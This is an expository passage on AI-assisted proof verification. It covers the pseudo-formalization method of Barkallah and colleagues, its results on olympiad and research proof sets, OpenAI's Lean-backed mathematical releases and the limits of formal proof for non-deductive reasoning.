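### Modules in ordinary language

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow the structure of formal proofs but keep ordinary language. A language model rewrites a proof as a series of modules, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The valid version of the argument about Maya's pens might become:

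- **Premises:** Maya starts with an even number of pens and gives 9 away.
- **Conclusion:** An odd number of pens is left.
- **Proof:** An even number minus an odd number is odd.

A module can use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the dependencies aren't circular. It can also inherit assumptions from a larger section, which avoids repeating them.

A language model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. This comes close to testing validity, because an earlier error does not make a later module wrong. Another call to the language model, the calibrator, reviews the reported errors and decides which ones count. The whole process can run several times, and an error reported in any run counts against the proof.

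In one example, a proof showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. This does not follow, because the set could contain 3 and −5. The checker found the error with the two claims next to each other in one module.

The team tested the method on Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad proofs described earlier, and on two new sets of research proofs. The comparison method gave the same language model the whole proof at once. Precision is the share of reported errors that match a known error, and recall is the share of known errors that the method reports.

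On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90 per cent of the wrong steps with either method after eight runs. With the modules, it wrongly flagged 28 per cent fewer correct steps per proof, so precision was higher at similar recall. When the task was only to decide whether a proof contained any error, the method had higher recall but not always higher precision.

The modules do not explain the whole improvement, because without the calibrator the method did worse than reading the whole proof at once. One reason may be that checking modules separately ignores inherited errors, which Hard2Verify counts. The calibrator also sees the original steps and can flag errors that the module checks missed. Removing the check that the rewritten proof matches the original made only a small difference.

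Research papers were much harder. The first new set contains 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. After eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40 per cent of these errors, though the modules did somewhat better. Both also reported several other errors per paper. Some may be real, since the authors disclosed only the errors they knew about. The precision is therefore unknown.

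The second set has 16 proofs from First Proof, the research-level challenge that Sun also used. Expert referees identified 24 errors in these proofs. On this set, a method had to locate an error and give the right reason for it. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modules had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for reading the whole proof. The difference in recall is about three errors, so Barkallah and colleagues are right to call the set very small.

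### Faithful statements and agreed premises

Mathematics is the field best suited to full formalisation, because mathematicians largely agree on axioms and definitions. Even there, Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries cover only part of modern research and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years.

Language models may be changing this. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from one model, all with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In October, it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a different, unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that some results without a formal proof could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces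 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version.

Mathematicians don't have to check the individual inferences in a Lean proof, but they still have to compare the formal theorem with the claim in the manuscript. If a definition leaves out a condition, Lean may have verified an easier theorem than the one claimed. Still, reading one theorem and its definitions usually takes much less work than reading a long proof.

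A prover will reject a good argument that relies on an unstated convention. Adding the convention as a premise solves this only if people agree that it belongs there. Mathematicians can usually look the convention up, but two lawyers may disagree about which unstated rule applies, and each could produce a formally valid argument from their own premises.

Many good arguments outside mathematics are not deductively valid. A doctor may conclude from a fever and a rash that a child probably has measles, but other illnesses also cause both symptoms. A prover could derive "the child has measles" from these symptoms only with an added premise such as "every child with a fever and a rash has measles", which is false. A reward for formal proof would therefore favour the version with the false premise over the doctor's more careful reasoning.
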